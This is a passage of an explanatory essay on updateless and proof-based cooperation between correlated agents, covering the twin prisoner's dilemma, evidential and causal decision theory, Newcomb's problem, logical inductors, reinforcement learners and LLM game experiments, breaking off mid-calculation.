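# Updateless choice and Löbian cooperation in dilemmas between correlated agents

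## The twin prisoner's dilemma and two ways to weigh an act

Updateless choice and Löbian cooperation are two proposals in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty. Both describe how self-interested agents might cooperate in a game they play only once. The agents' choices are correlated although neither influences the other, as when two copies of a computer program face the same decision in separate rooms. An updateless agent chooses a policy, a rule that specifies what it will do for each thing it might observe, and it judges policies without using some of what it now knows. A Löbian agent cooperates if it can prove that its partner will. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, explains why two such agents cooperate instead of waiting for each other.

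### The game

The game is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, the mathematician Albert Tucker gave it its name and its story. A prosecutor questions two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both keep silent. In points, with the agent's own payoff first:

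| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gains the agent exactly one point whatever the partner does. It earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone. By defecting, either player can go from 2 to 3 if both were cooperating, and a lone cooperator can go from 0 to 1. A player who abandons mutual defection alone drops from 1 to 0. Randomizing adds no other equilibrium, because cooperating with probability p lowers a player's expected score by p points. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 2 points instead of 1.

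The points stand for everything the players care about, and the puzzle is about agents that care only about their own points. An agent that valued its partner's points more than half as much as its own would have an ordinary reason to cooperate, since cooperating lowers its own score by one point and raises its partner's by two.

### Partners who think alike

The argument from dominance treats the partner's choice as unknown and independent of the agent's own. Hofstadter (1983) disputed this in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*. He sent twenty friends a letter asking each for a single move, C or D, which would count against all nineteen others. His payoffs were in dollars and slightly different (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator when the moves differed). Everyone would collect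 57 dollars if all cooperated and 19 if all defected.

Hofstadter argued for cooperating by analogy with arithmetic. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. If reasoning alone determines what to do in the letter's game, it determines the same choice for every rational player, so they all choose C or all choose D. A player who sees this only needs to compare the payoffs of those two outcomes. The argument is meant to hold even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes. A child who corrects a 49 to a 39 should change what she expects the other children to have written, though her correction doesn't affect their answers. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason in this way and count on one another to do so. He also checked whether superrational players would do better to randomise,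 each cooperating with the same probability, and found that they would not. With the payoffs in the table above, two players who each cooperate with probability x expect 1 + x points apiece, which is highest when x is 1.

Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, which earned the defectors 43 dollars each and the cooperators 15. Robert Axelrod, the political scientist whose computer tournaments had shown how well cooperative strategies do when the game repeats, had no qualms about defecting. The argument assumes that all the players follow it and rely on the others to follow it. The result suggests that this assumption fails for twenty clever people, but it doesn't refute the argument. The friends did not all reason the same way, and several of those who cooperated gave reasons unrelated to superrationality. Hofstadter granted that a player who believes its decision is independent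 of the others' should defect.

The premise that the friends lacked can hold for computer programs. If a deterministic program and its exact copy receive identical inputs, they logically must make the same choice, even when they are far apart. One can't defect while the other cooperates, so each gets 2 points if they cooperate or 1 if they defect. This is the purest form of the twin prisoner's dilemma. The term also covers partners that run nearly the same decision procedure, or the same one on slightly different inputs. Their choices are strongly correlated but not certain to match.

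### Two formulas for expected utility

Whether the match gives an agent a reason to cooperate depends on how the agent calculates the value of an act. The two main methods both average the possible payoffs, weighted by probability, but they use different probabilities.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each state of the world on condition that the agent takes the act. For an act A, states S and payoffs U:

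EDT value of A = Σ P(S | A) · U(A, S)

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds fixed whatever the act does not influence. In the version that David Lewis gave in 1981, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry sets beside several others, the sum runs over hypotheses K about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does:

CDT value of A = Σ P(K) · U(A, K)

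The probability of K is not conditioned on A. In the twin game the agent cannot influence its partner, so there are only two hypotheses, that the partner cooperates and that it defects. Let c be the agent's probability that the partner cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2c, and defecting is worth 3c + (1 − c), or 1 + 2c, which is one point more for every value of c. CDT therefore recommends defecting, as dominance reasoning does, however similar the players are.

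An EDT agent needs two numbers where the CDT agent needed one. Let p be the probability that the partner cooperates if the agent cooperates, and q the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 2p. Defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q), which is 1 + 2q. So the agent cooperates only if

2p > 1 + 2q, that is, p − q > 1/2.

The difference p − q is the correlation gap. Its threshold is one half because an agent gives up one point by cooperating and gains two when its partner cooperates.

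| | p | q | Gap | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | EDT choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect twins | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Close likeness | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Cooperate |
| Looser likeness | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | Defect |
| No visible link | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Defect |

If the partner makes the same choice seven times in ten, the correlation is still too weak for the EDT agent to cooperate. When p = q, as in the last row, the EDT agent's calculation is the same as the CDT agent's. Cooperating yields an expected 2p points and defecting yields 1 + 2p, so cooperating loses one point whatever the shared value is.

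Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, put the game with these payoffs to nine large language models, telling each how similar its partner's decision-making was on a scale from 0% to 100%. In their formal account the score is the chance that the partner comes along when the agent switches from defecting to cooperating, which makes it the correlation gap under another name and puts the point of indifference at 50%. Six of the nine models defected at 0% and cooperated fully at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score; such models tended to reason that they had no control over a separate decision-maker. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 moves the theoretical threshold down to 20%, and models that responded to the score duly began to cooperate at lower scores. I would not read too much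 into the curves, though

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated when high scores supposedly came from coin tosses or die rolls, which carry no information about a partner.

### Newcomb's problem and the quarrel over the twin

The same disagreement arises in a puzzle with only one player. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more whatever the opaque box holds, but taking only the opaque box is better news, because it is strong evidence that the box holds the million.

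Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same, because each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem in which the partner plays the role of the predictor. The payoff table above fits this exactly if the transparent box holds 1 point, the opaque box holds either 2 or 0, and cooperating means leaving the transparent box behind. Lewis also worked out how reliable the prediction must be before the two theories recommend different acts. If r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, the reliability, averaged over the two acts, must exceed (1 + r)/2. In the twin game that average is (1 + p − q)/2, so the condition becomes p − q > r. Here r is one half, so the partner must match the agent more than 75% of the time. With prizes of a thousand and a million, the threshold is 50.05%.

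Lewis still defected, however alike the partners might be, because a prisoner's own choice doesn't affect whether it gets its million. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends that verdict with an argument about frequencies. If people are paired at random from a single population in which some cooperate, the cooperators end up poorer than the defectors by exactly what cooperating costs. Cooperators can come out ahead if the pairs form within groups that differ in how often their members cooperate, but Neal attributes this to the luck of being in a group they did not choose.

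This is a good argument about people who are loosely alike, but it is much weaker for exact copies, because both always make the same choice. A CDT agent that gives its copy a 1% chance of cooperating values cooperation at 0.02 points, even though it knows it would receive 2 if it cooperated. Neal does accept taking one box when the predictor works by simulating the agent's thoughts, since the agent then can't tell whether it is the simulation, whose choice determines what goes in the box. But this reasoning requires the simulated agent to care what the real one receives. It doesn't help two copies that each want points only for themselves, because whichever copy the agent is, defecting still causes it to have one point more.

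### Likeness and prediction

The correlation gap can arise because the agents resemble each other, so that the same considerations push both toward the same choice, even if neither thinks about the other. It can also arise because the partner predicts what the agent will do and responds to the prediction, in which case the partner need not resemble the agent. Suppose the partner cooperates exactly when it predicts cooperation, and its predictions are right 90% of the time. Then p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, so cooperating is worth 1.8 points and defecting 1.2. The incentive to cooperate disappears if the partner predicts badly, or if it predicts perfectly but defects regardless.

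Likeness and prediction overlap a little, since an agent can predict another by using itself as a model. The distinction is still useful because the two remedies rely on different sides of it. Updatelessness works mainly through likeness, since two agents that have learned different things may look more alike from a standpoint before they learned them. Proof-based cooperation works mainly through prediction, where a proof about the partner's program serves as the forecast.

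### When the gap closes

The EDT calculation depends on p and q, which are the agent's own probabilities, so they can be nearly equal even when the two choices are in fact linked. Neal gives a simple model of how knowledge narrows the gap between p and q. An agent regards itself as a typical member of a population in which an unknown share cooperates. Its knowledge of that share is equivalent to having watched 2a earlier players, half of whom cooperated. Its own decision then counts as one more observation. Cooperating raises the expected share to (a + 1)/(2a + 1) and defecting lowers it to a/(2a + 1), so the gap is 1/(2a + 1).

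With a thousand dollars at stake against a million, an EDT agent in this position cooperates until its knowledge is equivalent to data on about a thousand earlier players. With the payoffs in the table above, the equivalent of data on one earlier player is enough to reduce the gap to one half, which removes the reason to cooperate. If the agent knows the share, and knows that each member chooses independently at that rate, its own decision gives it no further evidence about the partner, whatever common causes lie behind both choices.

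One of Hofstadter's friends, Scott Buresh, reasoned his way into this position. He assumed that everyone else went through the same mental process, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and concluded that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate. Then he held that number fixed, calculated that defecting would pay him about three times as much, and defected. He used his similarity to the others to predict their choices, then treated his own choice as having no bearing on that prediction.

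The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, replies on behalf of EDT that if two agents deliberate in the same way, neither can know the outcome until it has decided, and until then each must treat either decision as evidence of the other's. This reply works for an agent that is still uncertain of its own choice. But an agent that can predict itself well may already be confident of what the shared procedure will output, and that knowledge can screen off its act, so that the act gives no further evidence about the partner. What can an agent do when its own p and q are nearly equal, even though the partner is its twin?

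## Why an agent that knows its own policy stops seeing the correlation

An EDT agent can fail to account for its correlation with a twin because it knows its own policy. EDT uses the probability of a state S given an act A, which is P(S and A) divided by P(A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this ratio is defined only if P(A) is above zero. An agent certain that it will defect gives cooperation a probability of zero, so it has no defined value for p, the probability that its partner cooperates if it cooperates itself. It can choose any value for p without contradicting its other beliefs. If it chooses a low one, it defects, and because it never cooperates, it never gets the evidence that would correct that value.

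The usual remedy is exploration, where the agent occasionally ignores its reasoning and picks an act at random. If it explores 2% of the time by flipping a fair coin between the two acts, it follows its policy 99% of the time and does the opposite 1% of the time. Both acts now have positive probability, so p and q are both defined, but they may still be equal.

### How the gap closes

Suppose the twins run the same decision procedure and each explores using its own random bits. The agent observes nothing before it acts, so its policy is the act it takes when it isn't exploring. The gap then closes in four steps.

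1. The agent knows its own policy, perhaps because it has faced many similar choices.
2. Its twin runs the same procedure on the same inputs, so the agent knows the twin's policy too.
3. The only thing still uncertain about either act is how the random bits will fall.
4. The agent's bits carry no information about the twin's bits, so its act carries no information about the twin's act.

Let r be the known probability that each twin cooperates. Then p and q both equal r, so cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth 1 + 2r. If the policy is to defect, r is 0.01, and the agent compares 0.02 with 1.02. If the policy is to cooperate, r is 0.99, and it compares 1.98 with 2.98. Defecting is worth one point more in both cases, so the agent prefers to defect even if it knows its policy is to cooperate. The twins end up with about 1.01 points each, though a policy of cooperating would have given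 them 1.99.

The shared policy screens off one twin's act from the other's. C screens off S from E if P(E | C and S) = P(E | C), which means that anyone who knows C learns nothing more about E from S.

This can happen even when the agent isn't completely certain of its policy. Suppose it is unsure whether the shared policy is to cooperate or to defect, and each twin independently departs from it 1% of the time. The table shows what happens as the agent becomes more confident that the policy is to defect.

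| Probability that the policy is to cooperate | p | q | Gap | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.960 | 1.96 | 1.04 |
| 5% | 0.832 | 0.011 | 0.822 | 1.66 | 1.02 |
| 1% | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.490 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.098 | 0.010 | 0.088 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| 0% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

At 5% the agent still cooperates. If it finds itself cooperating, either its policy was to cooperate or the coin made it depart from a policy of defecting. The agent can infer something about its twin only from the first explanation, which implies that the twin is probably cooperating too. The gap drops below one half roughly when the second explanation becomes more likely than the first, which happens when the agent's doubt about its policy is about as small as its chance of departing from it. An agent that departs from its policy less often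 must therefore be correspondingly more certain of that policy before it stops seeing the correlation.

### Ratifiability

Some philosophers wanted EDT to give this result. Richard Jeffrey developed EDT in *The Logic of Decision*, but examples like Newcomb's problem convinced him that conditional expectation sometimes picks the wrong act. In the second edition, in 1983, he added the requirement that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent knows it is the choice it will make. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gave the requirement a precise form. Let K range over the possible states of whatever the agent cannot influence, and define the value of an act B on the supposition that the agent will take A:

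U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) · U(B, K)

An act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B. The agent uses its choice as evidence about the world, as EDT does, and then holds the resulting beliefs fixed while it compares all its acts, as CDT does.

In the twin game, an agent that supposes it will cooperate expects its partner to cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 1 + 2p, so cooperation isn't ratifiable. If the agent supposes it will defect, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting 1 + 2q, so defection is ratifiable. Both results hold for every p and q, even for exact copies, where p = 1 and q = 0. Ratifiability is therefore a stronger requirement than self-knowledge alone, which leads an EDT agent to defect only if it brings p and q close together.

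Skyrms also showed how self-knowledge can make the demand redundant. Suppose an agent will learn something and then choose the act with the highest causal expected utility, and it already knows which act it would choose for each thing it might learn. Skyrms proved that such an agent is certain in advance that it will take a ratifiable act. The learning could consist of "just sitting and thinking". In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, so the agent gives one-boxing a probability of zero from the start, and the EDT value of one-boxing is undefined. Cooperation in the twin game also gets a probability of zero and an undefined EDT value. Exploration would make that value defined, but with independent bits EDT would still favour defecting.

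The lemma shows how completely an agent's knowledge of its own decision rule can remove the cases where CDT and EDT disagree. It can't show that an EDT agent must defect, because it assumes that the agent maximizes causal expected utility.

### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a sophisticated EDT agent would reach CDT's verdict through introspection. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the idea with an agent who feels a tickle in the little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. The agent knows from the tickle whether the million is there, so its choice gives it no further evidence. Eells thought that rational agents always have an equivalent of the tickle in their knowledge of their own beliefs and desires. Whatever makes the agent predictable must influence its choice through those beliefs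 and desires, so once the agent knows them, the choice is no longer evidence about the prediction.

The argument works only if the agent knows both its beliefs and desires and how they lead to its choice. The philosopher Paul Horwich objected that an agent may not know how it chooses. It might doubt, for instance, that it chooses by maximizing expected utility, and then its choice would still give it new information.

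Skyrms raised a different problem, about how deliberation proceeds. In his model, as Huttegger describes it, the agent gradually becomes more confident that it will take whichever act currently has the higher conditional expectation, and the correlation shrinks as the agent approaches certainty. An agent that starts out undecided in Newcomb's problem first moves toward one-boxing. Deliberation stops when the correlation has weakened so much that the two acts look equally good. The agent is then nearly sure that it will take one box, and some correlation remains.

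The twin game behaves the same way if the correlation follows the figures in the table. The figures are symmetrical, so an agent that is 99% sure its policy is to cooperate also has a gap of 0.49. An agent that starts at 50% grows steadily more confident that it will cooperate and settles at about 99%, where the gap is exactly one half. An agent that starts below about 1% ends up certain to defect. An agent that learns its policy through this kind of deliberation can therefore end up almost certain to cooperate.

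Huttegger replies that an agent shouldn't stop there, because its choice still carries evidence that it hasn't taken into account. In his model, p and q keep moving toward each other even while the two acts look equally good, and the agent always ends up two-boxing. This avoids the stall only because the model assumes that introspection will eventually remove all of the correlation. That assumption is reasonable if the agent can discover everything about itself that the predictor knows, but much less so if the predictor has better information. Huttegger also accepts that EDT and CDT may still disagree when an agent expects to carry out its choices imperfectly.

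### Agents that learn what they will do

Eells assumes that his agent knows its own mind, but for one kind of algorithm, self-knowledge has been proved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes how a computer program could assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet had time to prove or refute. Ordinary probability theory can't do this because it requires certainty about every logical consequence of what one already knows.

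Their method treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a probability of 50% means that anyone may buy or sell the share for 50 cents. A separate process slowly supplies proved theorems. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with a strategy computable in polynomial time can exploit the market. The prices must therefore come to reflect any pattern that such a trader could profit from. For example, if there is no efficient way to predict distant digits of π, the inductor eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to a distant digit being 7.

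Statements about the inductor's own prices are also mathematical statements, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives two results about them. First, if an efficient program can describe a pattern in the inductor's probabilities, the inductor learns whether that description is true, with an error that shrinks to zero. Second, the inductor can price sentences that refer to their own price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its price today is below 5 cents. If the price were reliably below 5 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would profit by buying it. If the price were reliably above 5 cents, the sentence would be false and they would profit by selling it, so the price converges to 5 cents.

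The second result shows how an agent can explore without a source of randomness. On each day n, the agent considers a sentence S that is true exactly when the inductor gives S a probability below ε, and it explores if S is true. The inductor learns to give S a probability of about ε and can't predict S much better than that, so the exploration looks random to the agent even though the agent is deterministic. When the agent explores, it takes the act it least expected to take while exploring. If there are two acts, it takes each with a long-run frequency of at least ε/2.

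Researchers have used this scheme to build an evidential and a causal agent:

- LIEDT takes the act a with the highest expected utility given that it takes a.
- LICDT takes the act a with the highest expected utility given that it explores and takes a.

LICDT treats its exploration as a randomized trial. A drug trial assigns treatments at random so that patients' health can't influence which treatment they get, and LICDT relies on random acts for the same reason. The extra condition is meant to remove any correlation that doesn't come from the act's own effects.

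### Why LIEDT takes both boxes

LIEDT doesn't take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor knows no more about the agent than the agent knows about itself.

Let x be the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the agent taking one box. The predictor uses the same inductor and fills the opaque box with probability x. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 1. We subtract 1 from every payoff, which doesn't affect the comparison. The agent's utility is then 10x − 1 if it takes one box and 10x if it takes both.

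The proof that LIEDT comes to take both boxes starts with exploration, which keeps the probability of each act from falling toward zero, so both conditional expectations exist. By the self-knowledge theorem, the error in the inductor's estimate of x shrinks to zero. Conditioning on an act can magnify that error only by a bounded factor, because the act's probability has a floor. The expected utility therefore approaches 10x − 1 given one-boxing and 10x given two-boxing. The value of x is the same in both expressions because it is a fact about the inductor that the agent already knows. Two-boxing's advantage approaches one point, so from some day onward the agent takes both boxes whenever it isn't exploring.

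After that, x falls to about ε/2. With exploration at 2%, the agent earns about 0.1 when it takes both boxes. An agent that took one box on every day it wasn't exploring would earn about 8.9 on those days.

LIEDT defects in the twin game for the same reason, if the partner's exploration is independent.

The result changes if the predictor knows the act itself. The 10 then arrives exactly when the agent takes one box, so one-boxing is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and two-boxing is worth 0. LIEDT therefore takes one box. LICDT does too, because a perfect predictor also foresees exploratory acts, so in LICDT's trials the 10 arrives whenever the agent takes one box. An exact copy has the same effect in the twin game. If both twins use the same inductor on the same day and consult the same exploration sentence, they explore together and always act alike, so p is 1 and q is 0, and both kinds of agent cooperate.

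### The law of logical causality

LICDT takes one box against a perfect predictor, although it was meant to be the causal agent. A conjecture called the law of logical causality describes what the two agents have in common. Under this conjecture, an agent has to treat an event as an effect of its act if learning of the event would change the probability the agent gives to that act, even if the event came earlier.

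By this rule, a perfect prediction counts as an effect because learning it would tell the agent what it is about to do. A prediction made with the agent's own inductor doesn't count, because the agent already knows it. Likewise, if the agent knows its policy and its twin explores independently, learning the twin's act wouldn't change what the agent expects to do, so the agent treats that act as fixed. If the twins share their exploration, learning the twin's act would tell the agent what it is about to do, so the agent treats that act as something it controls.

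This can make the agent lose points. In a problem called XOR blackmail, there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would make the agent lose 2 points. A researcher who can foresee both the disaster and the agent's response writes to ask for 1 point only if either the disaster has occurred or the agent will pay, but not both. Suppose the agent explores even more rarely than disasters occur. Whenever LICDT gets the letter and explores by paying, there is no disaster, and whenever it explores by refusing, there is one. It concludes that paying is better and pays. But paying only affects when the letters arrive, not whether disasters occur. An agent that always pays loses 1.01 points per round on average, and one that always refuses loses 0.02.

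The law is an informal conjecture with a condition on the environment. EDT and CDT are supposed to agree if the agent knows its policy, obeys the law and faces an environment that responds the same way whether or not an act was exploratory. The last condition matters in the twin game. Suppose the partner's policy is always to defect, but it shares the agent's exploration bits. The two always match on exploratory rounds, so LICDT learns that cooperation brings 2 points and defection brings 1. It then cooperates on all the other rounds too and gets nothing, because the partner defects on those rounds.

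### What happens when inductors play each other

*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* argues that agents using separate inductors of similar strength won't learn to cooperate by playing many rounds. It adapts the proof from *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997), which is about players that learn from their opponents' past moves.

Suppose a referee draws a combination of acts at random from a probability distribution and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying, given what its instruction suggests about the others. This means each instruction has to be ratifiable, a connection Skyrms traced in the work of the economist Robert Aumann. Correlated equilibrium allows for more than Nash equilibrium does. In Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each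 hopes the other will swerve, the inductors could settle into taking turns, with one swerving on odd days and the other on even days.

The argument for convergence groups the days on which an inductor's probabilities were nearly the same. Inductors are calibrated, so within each group the opponents' moves occur about as often as the inductor expected. Apart from exploration, the inductor chose a best response to those expectations. If an act is a best response to each of several distributions, it is also a best response to any average of them. So each act was a best response to the opponents' actual play, averaged over all the days on which the inductor took that act. If this holds for every player and every act, the long-run frequencies form a correlated equilibrium.

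For the prisoner's dilemma this means mutual defection. Let μ(C, C) and μ(C, D) be the probabilities that the referee tells the first player to cooperate while telling the second to cooperate or to defect. Disobeying an instruction to cooperate gains the first player one point in either case, so always disobeying it would raise that player's expected payoff by μ(C, C) + μ(C, D). In equilibrium this gain can't be positive, so both probabilities are zero. The same calculation for the second player shows that μ(D, C) is zero, so the referee always tells both players to defect.

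The argument assumes "no subjective dependencies", which means that, in the limit, conditioning on its own move doesn't change a player's probabilities for the others' moves. In the twin game, this means p = q. An EDT agent with p = q defects anyway, so the convergence result adds little to the case for defection here. The hard part is showing that the assumption is true, and a reader commenting beneath the argument asks whether anyone has a proof for a non-trivial case, such as perfectly symmetric players. Exact copies that share their exploration are a counterexample, since each one's move reveals the other's.

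The assumption also fails when one player is much stronger. Suppose an inductor wants to mismatch an opponent that can simulate its best act but can't predict its exploration. Matching on heads earns the inductor a small prize, and matching on tails earns nothing. The inductor can mismatch the opponent only while exploring, so it settles for heads and the small prize. In equilibrium, it would randomize about equally between heads and tails.

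### Must exploration be independent?

With a known policy, the whole gap depends on the random bits. Suppose the twins use the same bits with probability s, and independent bits otherwise. When the bits are the same, so are the acts. The probabilities become

p = s + (1 − s)r and q = (1 − s)r,

so the gap is s, whatever the policy. The agent cooperates if s is above one half. With s = 0.6 and a policy of defecting 99% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.208 and defecting 1.008, so the agent abandons that policy. A policy of cooperating is then stable, because changing r leaves the gap at 0.6.

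Bas van Fraassen had already found a version of this case, which Jeffrey reported in 1983. Two similar prisoners may each fail to carry out their choice, and these slips are highly correlated. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) used the case against the tickle defence. A prisoner can know everything about its own beliefs, desires and deliberation, but a slip doesn't come from any of these, so this knowledge can't screen off the correlation between slips. EDT therefore recommends cooperating. Armendt counts this as a failure of EDT because he thinks a prisoner should defect. Someone who wants twins to cooperate could count it as a success.

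Eells and the philosopher Elliott Sober replied that an agent should regard the direction of its slips as random. They argued that deliberating would have little point if the agent expected its act to match its partner's regardless of what it chose. Armendt answered that this is true only in the extreme case. If slips are correlated but uncommon, the agent's choice still usually determines its act, and the agent still needs advice about what to choose.

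Armendt has the stronger argument here, and this is especially clear for software. Exploration is a slip that the designer builds in on purpose, and the designer also chooses the source of the random bits. Two copies of a program explore together if they have the same random seed, but with different seeds they explore separately, and knowing their own policy then leads them to defect. It is strange for cooperation to depend on the seed, which has nothing to do with why the programs think alike and affects only a small fraction of their acts.

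### Must an agent know its own policy?

Isaac Levi held that an agent can't predict its own act while deliberating, so it has no probabilities for the acts it is choosing among. If he is right, self-knowledge can't close the gap, but EDT doesn't benefit, since it needs those probabilities to calculate p and q. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, replies that agents may sensibly assign probabilities to their own acts. Bets are a poor way to measure these probabilities, because betting on an act can affect whether the agent does it.

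An agent may also be unable to predict its act because every prediction would change its mind. Skyrms describes a mean demon that predicts which of two acts the agent will take and attaches a penalty to that act alone, 50 points for one act and 100 for the other. Whichever act the agent expects to take, it prefers the other. Its beliefs are stable only if they give the act with the smaller penalty a probability of 2/3, which makes the two acts equally bad. The agent then knows the probability of each act, though not which one it will take. That would be enough to close the gap between twins that randomize independently, since the argument requires only that r be known.

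The premise that an agent knows its own policy is weakest for agents that haven't had long to think. The theorems about logical inductors hold in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues warn that the bounds on convergence speed are poor. An early inductor's uncertainty about its policy may still exceed its exploration rate, in which case it can see the correlation and cooperate. Some proposals for updateless agents therefore let an early inductor choose the policy. An inductor learns its own policy from a long sequence of similar decisions, while reinforcement learners and self-predicting Bayesian agents acquire this knowledge, or fail to, in other ways. An agent that meets its twin for the first time may cooperate because it doesn't yet know what it will do, and then defect after enough practice.

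## Learning agents that lose the correlation and learning agents that keep it

An agent can lose the correlation with its twin without reasoning about its own policy. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different acts and comes to favour those that earn more reward. Common forms of this training push twins toward defection. But an idealized learner that also predicts its own acts can keep cooperating after it has learned what it will do.

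### Learning what each act is worth

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies situations in which the outcome depends on the agent's policy as well as on the act it takes. In one example, a self-driving car chooses between careful and aggressive driving. If it chose at random each day, other drivers wouldn't know which to expect, and careful driving would probably look better than aggressive driving. But if cars of this type are always careful, other drivers learn this and start cutting them off. Newcomb's problem works the same way if the predictor knows how likely the agent is to take each act but not which act it will take.

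The learners in this analysis are value-based. They keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the reward each act brings, and correct it with experience. Bell and colleagues assume that the probability that the learner takes the acts with the highest Q-values approaches 1, and that if its policy settles, its Q-values approach the rewards each act actually earns under that policy. They prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one under which no other act would earn more than the acts the learner takes. If another act did earn more, its Q-value would eventually exceed theirs and the learner would change its policy.

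Suppose the twin draws its act independently from the same policy. A policy is then ratifiable only if it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, which in the prisoner's dilemma means always defecting. Whatever the current policy, the learner finds that defecting earns one point more than cooperating. Yet the policy that earns the most is to always cooperate. Q-values don't reflect this because they compare acts under the current policy, and the benefit comes from changing the policy both agents share.

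A learner that assigns values to whole policies would detect the benefit of cooperating, because it could cooperate for a while and record 2 points a round, then defect for a while and record 1. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners generally come to choose the policy that EDT would rank highest among those they consider. A value-based learner also does well if the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, or if the learner and its twin share their random bits, because the reward then depends on the act in the ordinary way.

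The result is weaker for a learner that stops exploring. The acts it still takes must all earn the same, but this is always true if it takes only one act. A learner that stops exploring while cooperating can therefore cooperate forever, because it never finds out what defecting would earn.

### Learners that never settle

The theorem limits which policies a learner can settle on, but some learners never settle on one. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to whichever of two cities the agent is more likely to choose. The only ratifiable policy is to choose between the cities with a fair coin. An agent that takes its highest-valued act except when it explores can't settle on that policy, so it keeps switching which city it favors.

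Agents whose probability of choosing an act rises more gradually with its value can sometimes learn to randomize correctly. But Bell and colleagues constructed a three-act problem in which learning drives even these agents away from the only ratifiable policy whenever they get close to it. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose each move with the same probability as the agent, where a win added 1 point and a loss subtracted 10. Agents that mostly took their highest-valued act cycled through the moves, and the cycles grew longer over time.

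Suppose a learner in the twin game values each act at its average past reward, rarely explores, and starts out cooperating. When it explores by defecting, it earns about 3 points, so defection soon looks better and the learner switches. Its twin follows the same policy and switches at the same time, so defecting now earns only about 1. After about as many rounds of mutual defection as there were exploratory defections, the average for defection falls below 2 and both go back to cooperating.

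The policy never settles, which is consistent with the theorem, but the twins cooperate in nearly every round. This requires them to switch at the same time, and two learners with separate experiences would soon stop doing so. But twins that start out defecting keep defecting, because exploratory cooperation earns them almost nothing.

### Grading a model against its own copies

A 2026 experiment, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, tested whether this kind of pressure also changes a language model's views on decision theory. The model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, played against another instance with the same weights and prompt. Each player earned 1 point for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. These payoffs are each one point lower than those used so far, so an EDT agent still needs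 a correlation gap above one half to cooperate. In one prompt, two market vendors each decided whether to hold their price or slash it.

The experimenters chose 32 prompts that differed in how often Kimi initially cooperated. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. An answer's grade was its average payoff against the other 15 answers to the same prompt. Training made answers with above-average grades more likely and those with below-average grades less likely. It converged after 70 steps.

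A short calculation shows why this favours defection. Cooperating costs the player 1 point and gives its partner 2. If k of the n answers in a group cooperate, the grades are:

Cooperator: 2(k − 1)/(n − 1) − 1

Defector: 2k/(n − 1)

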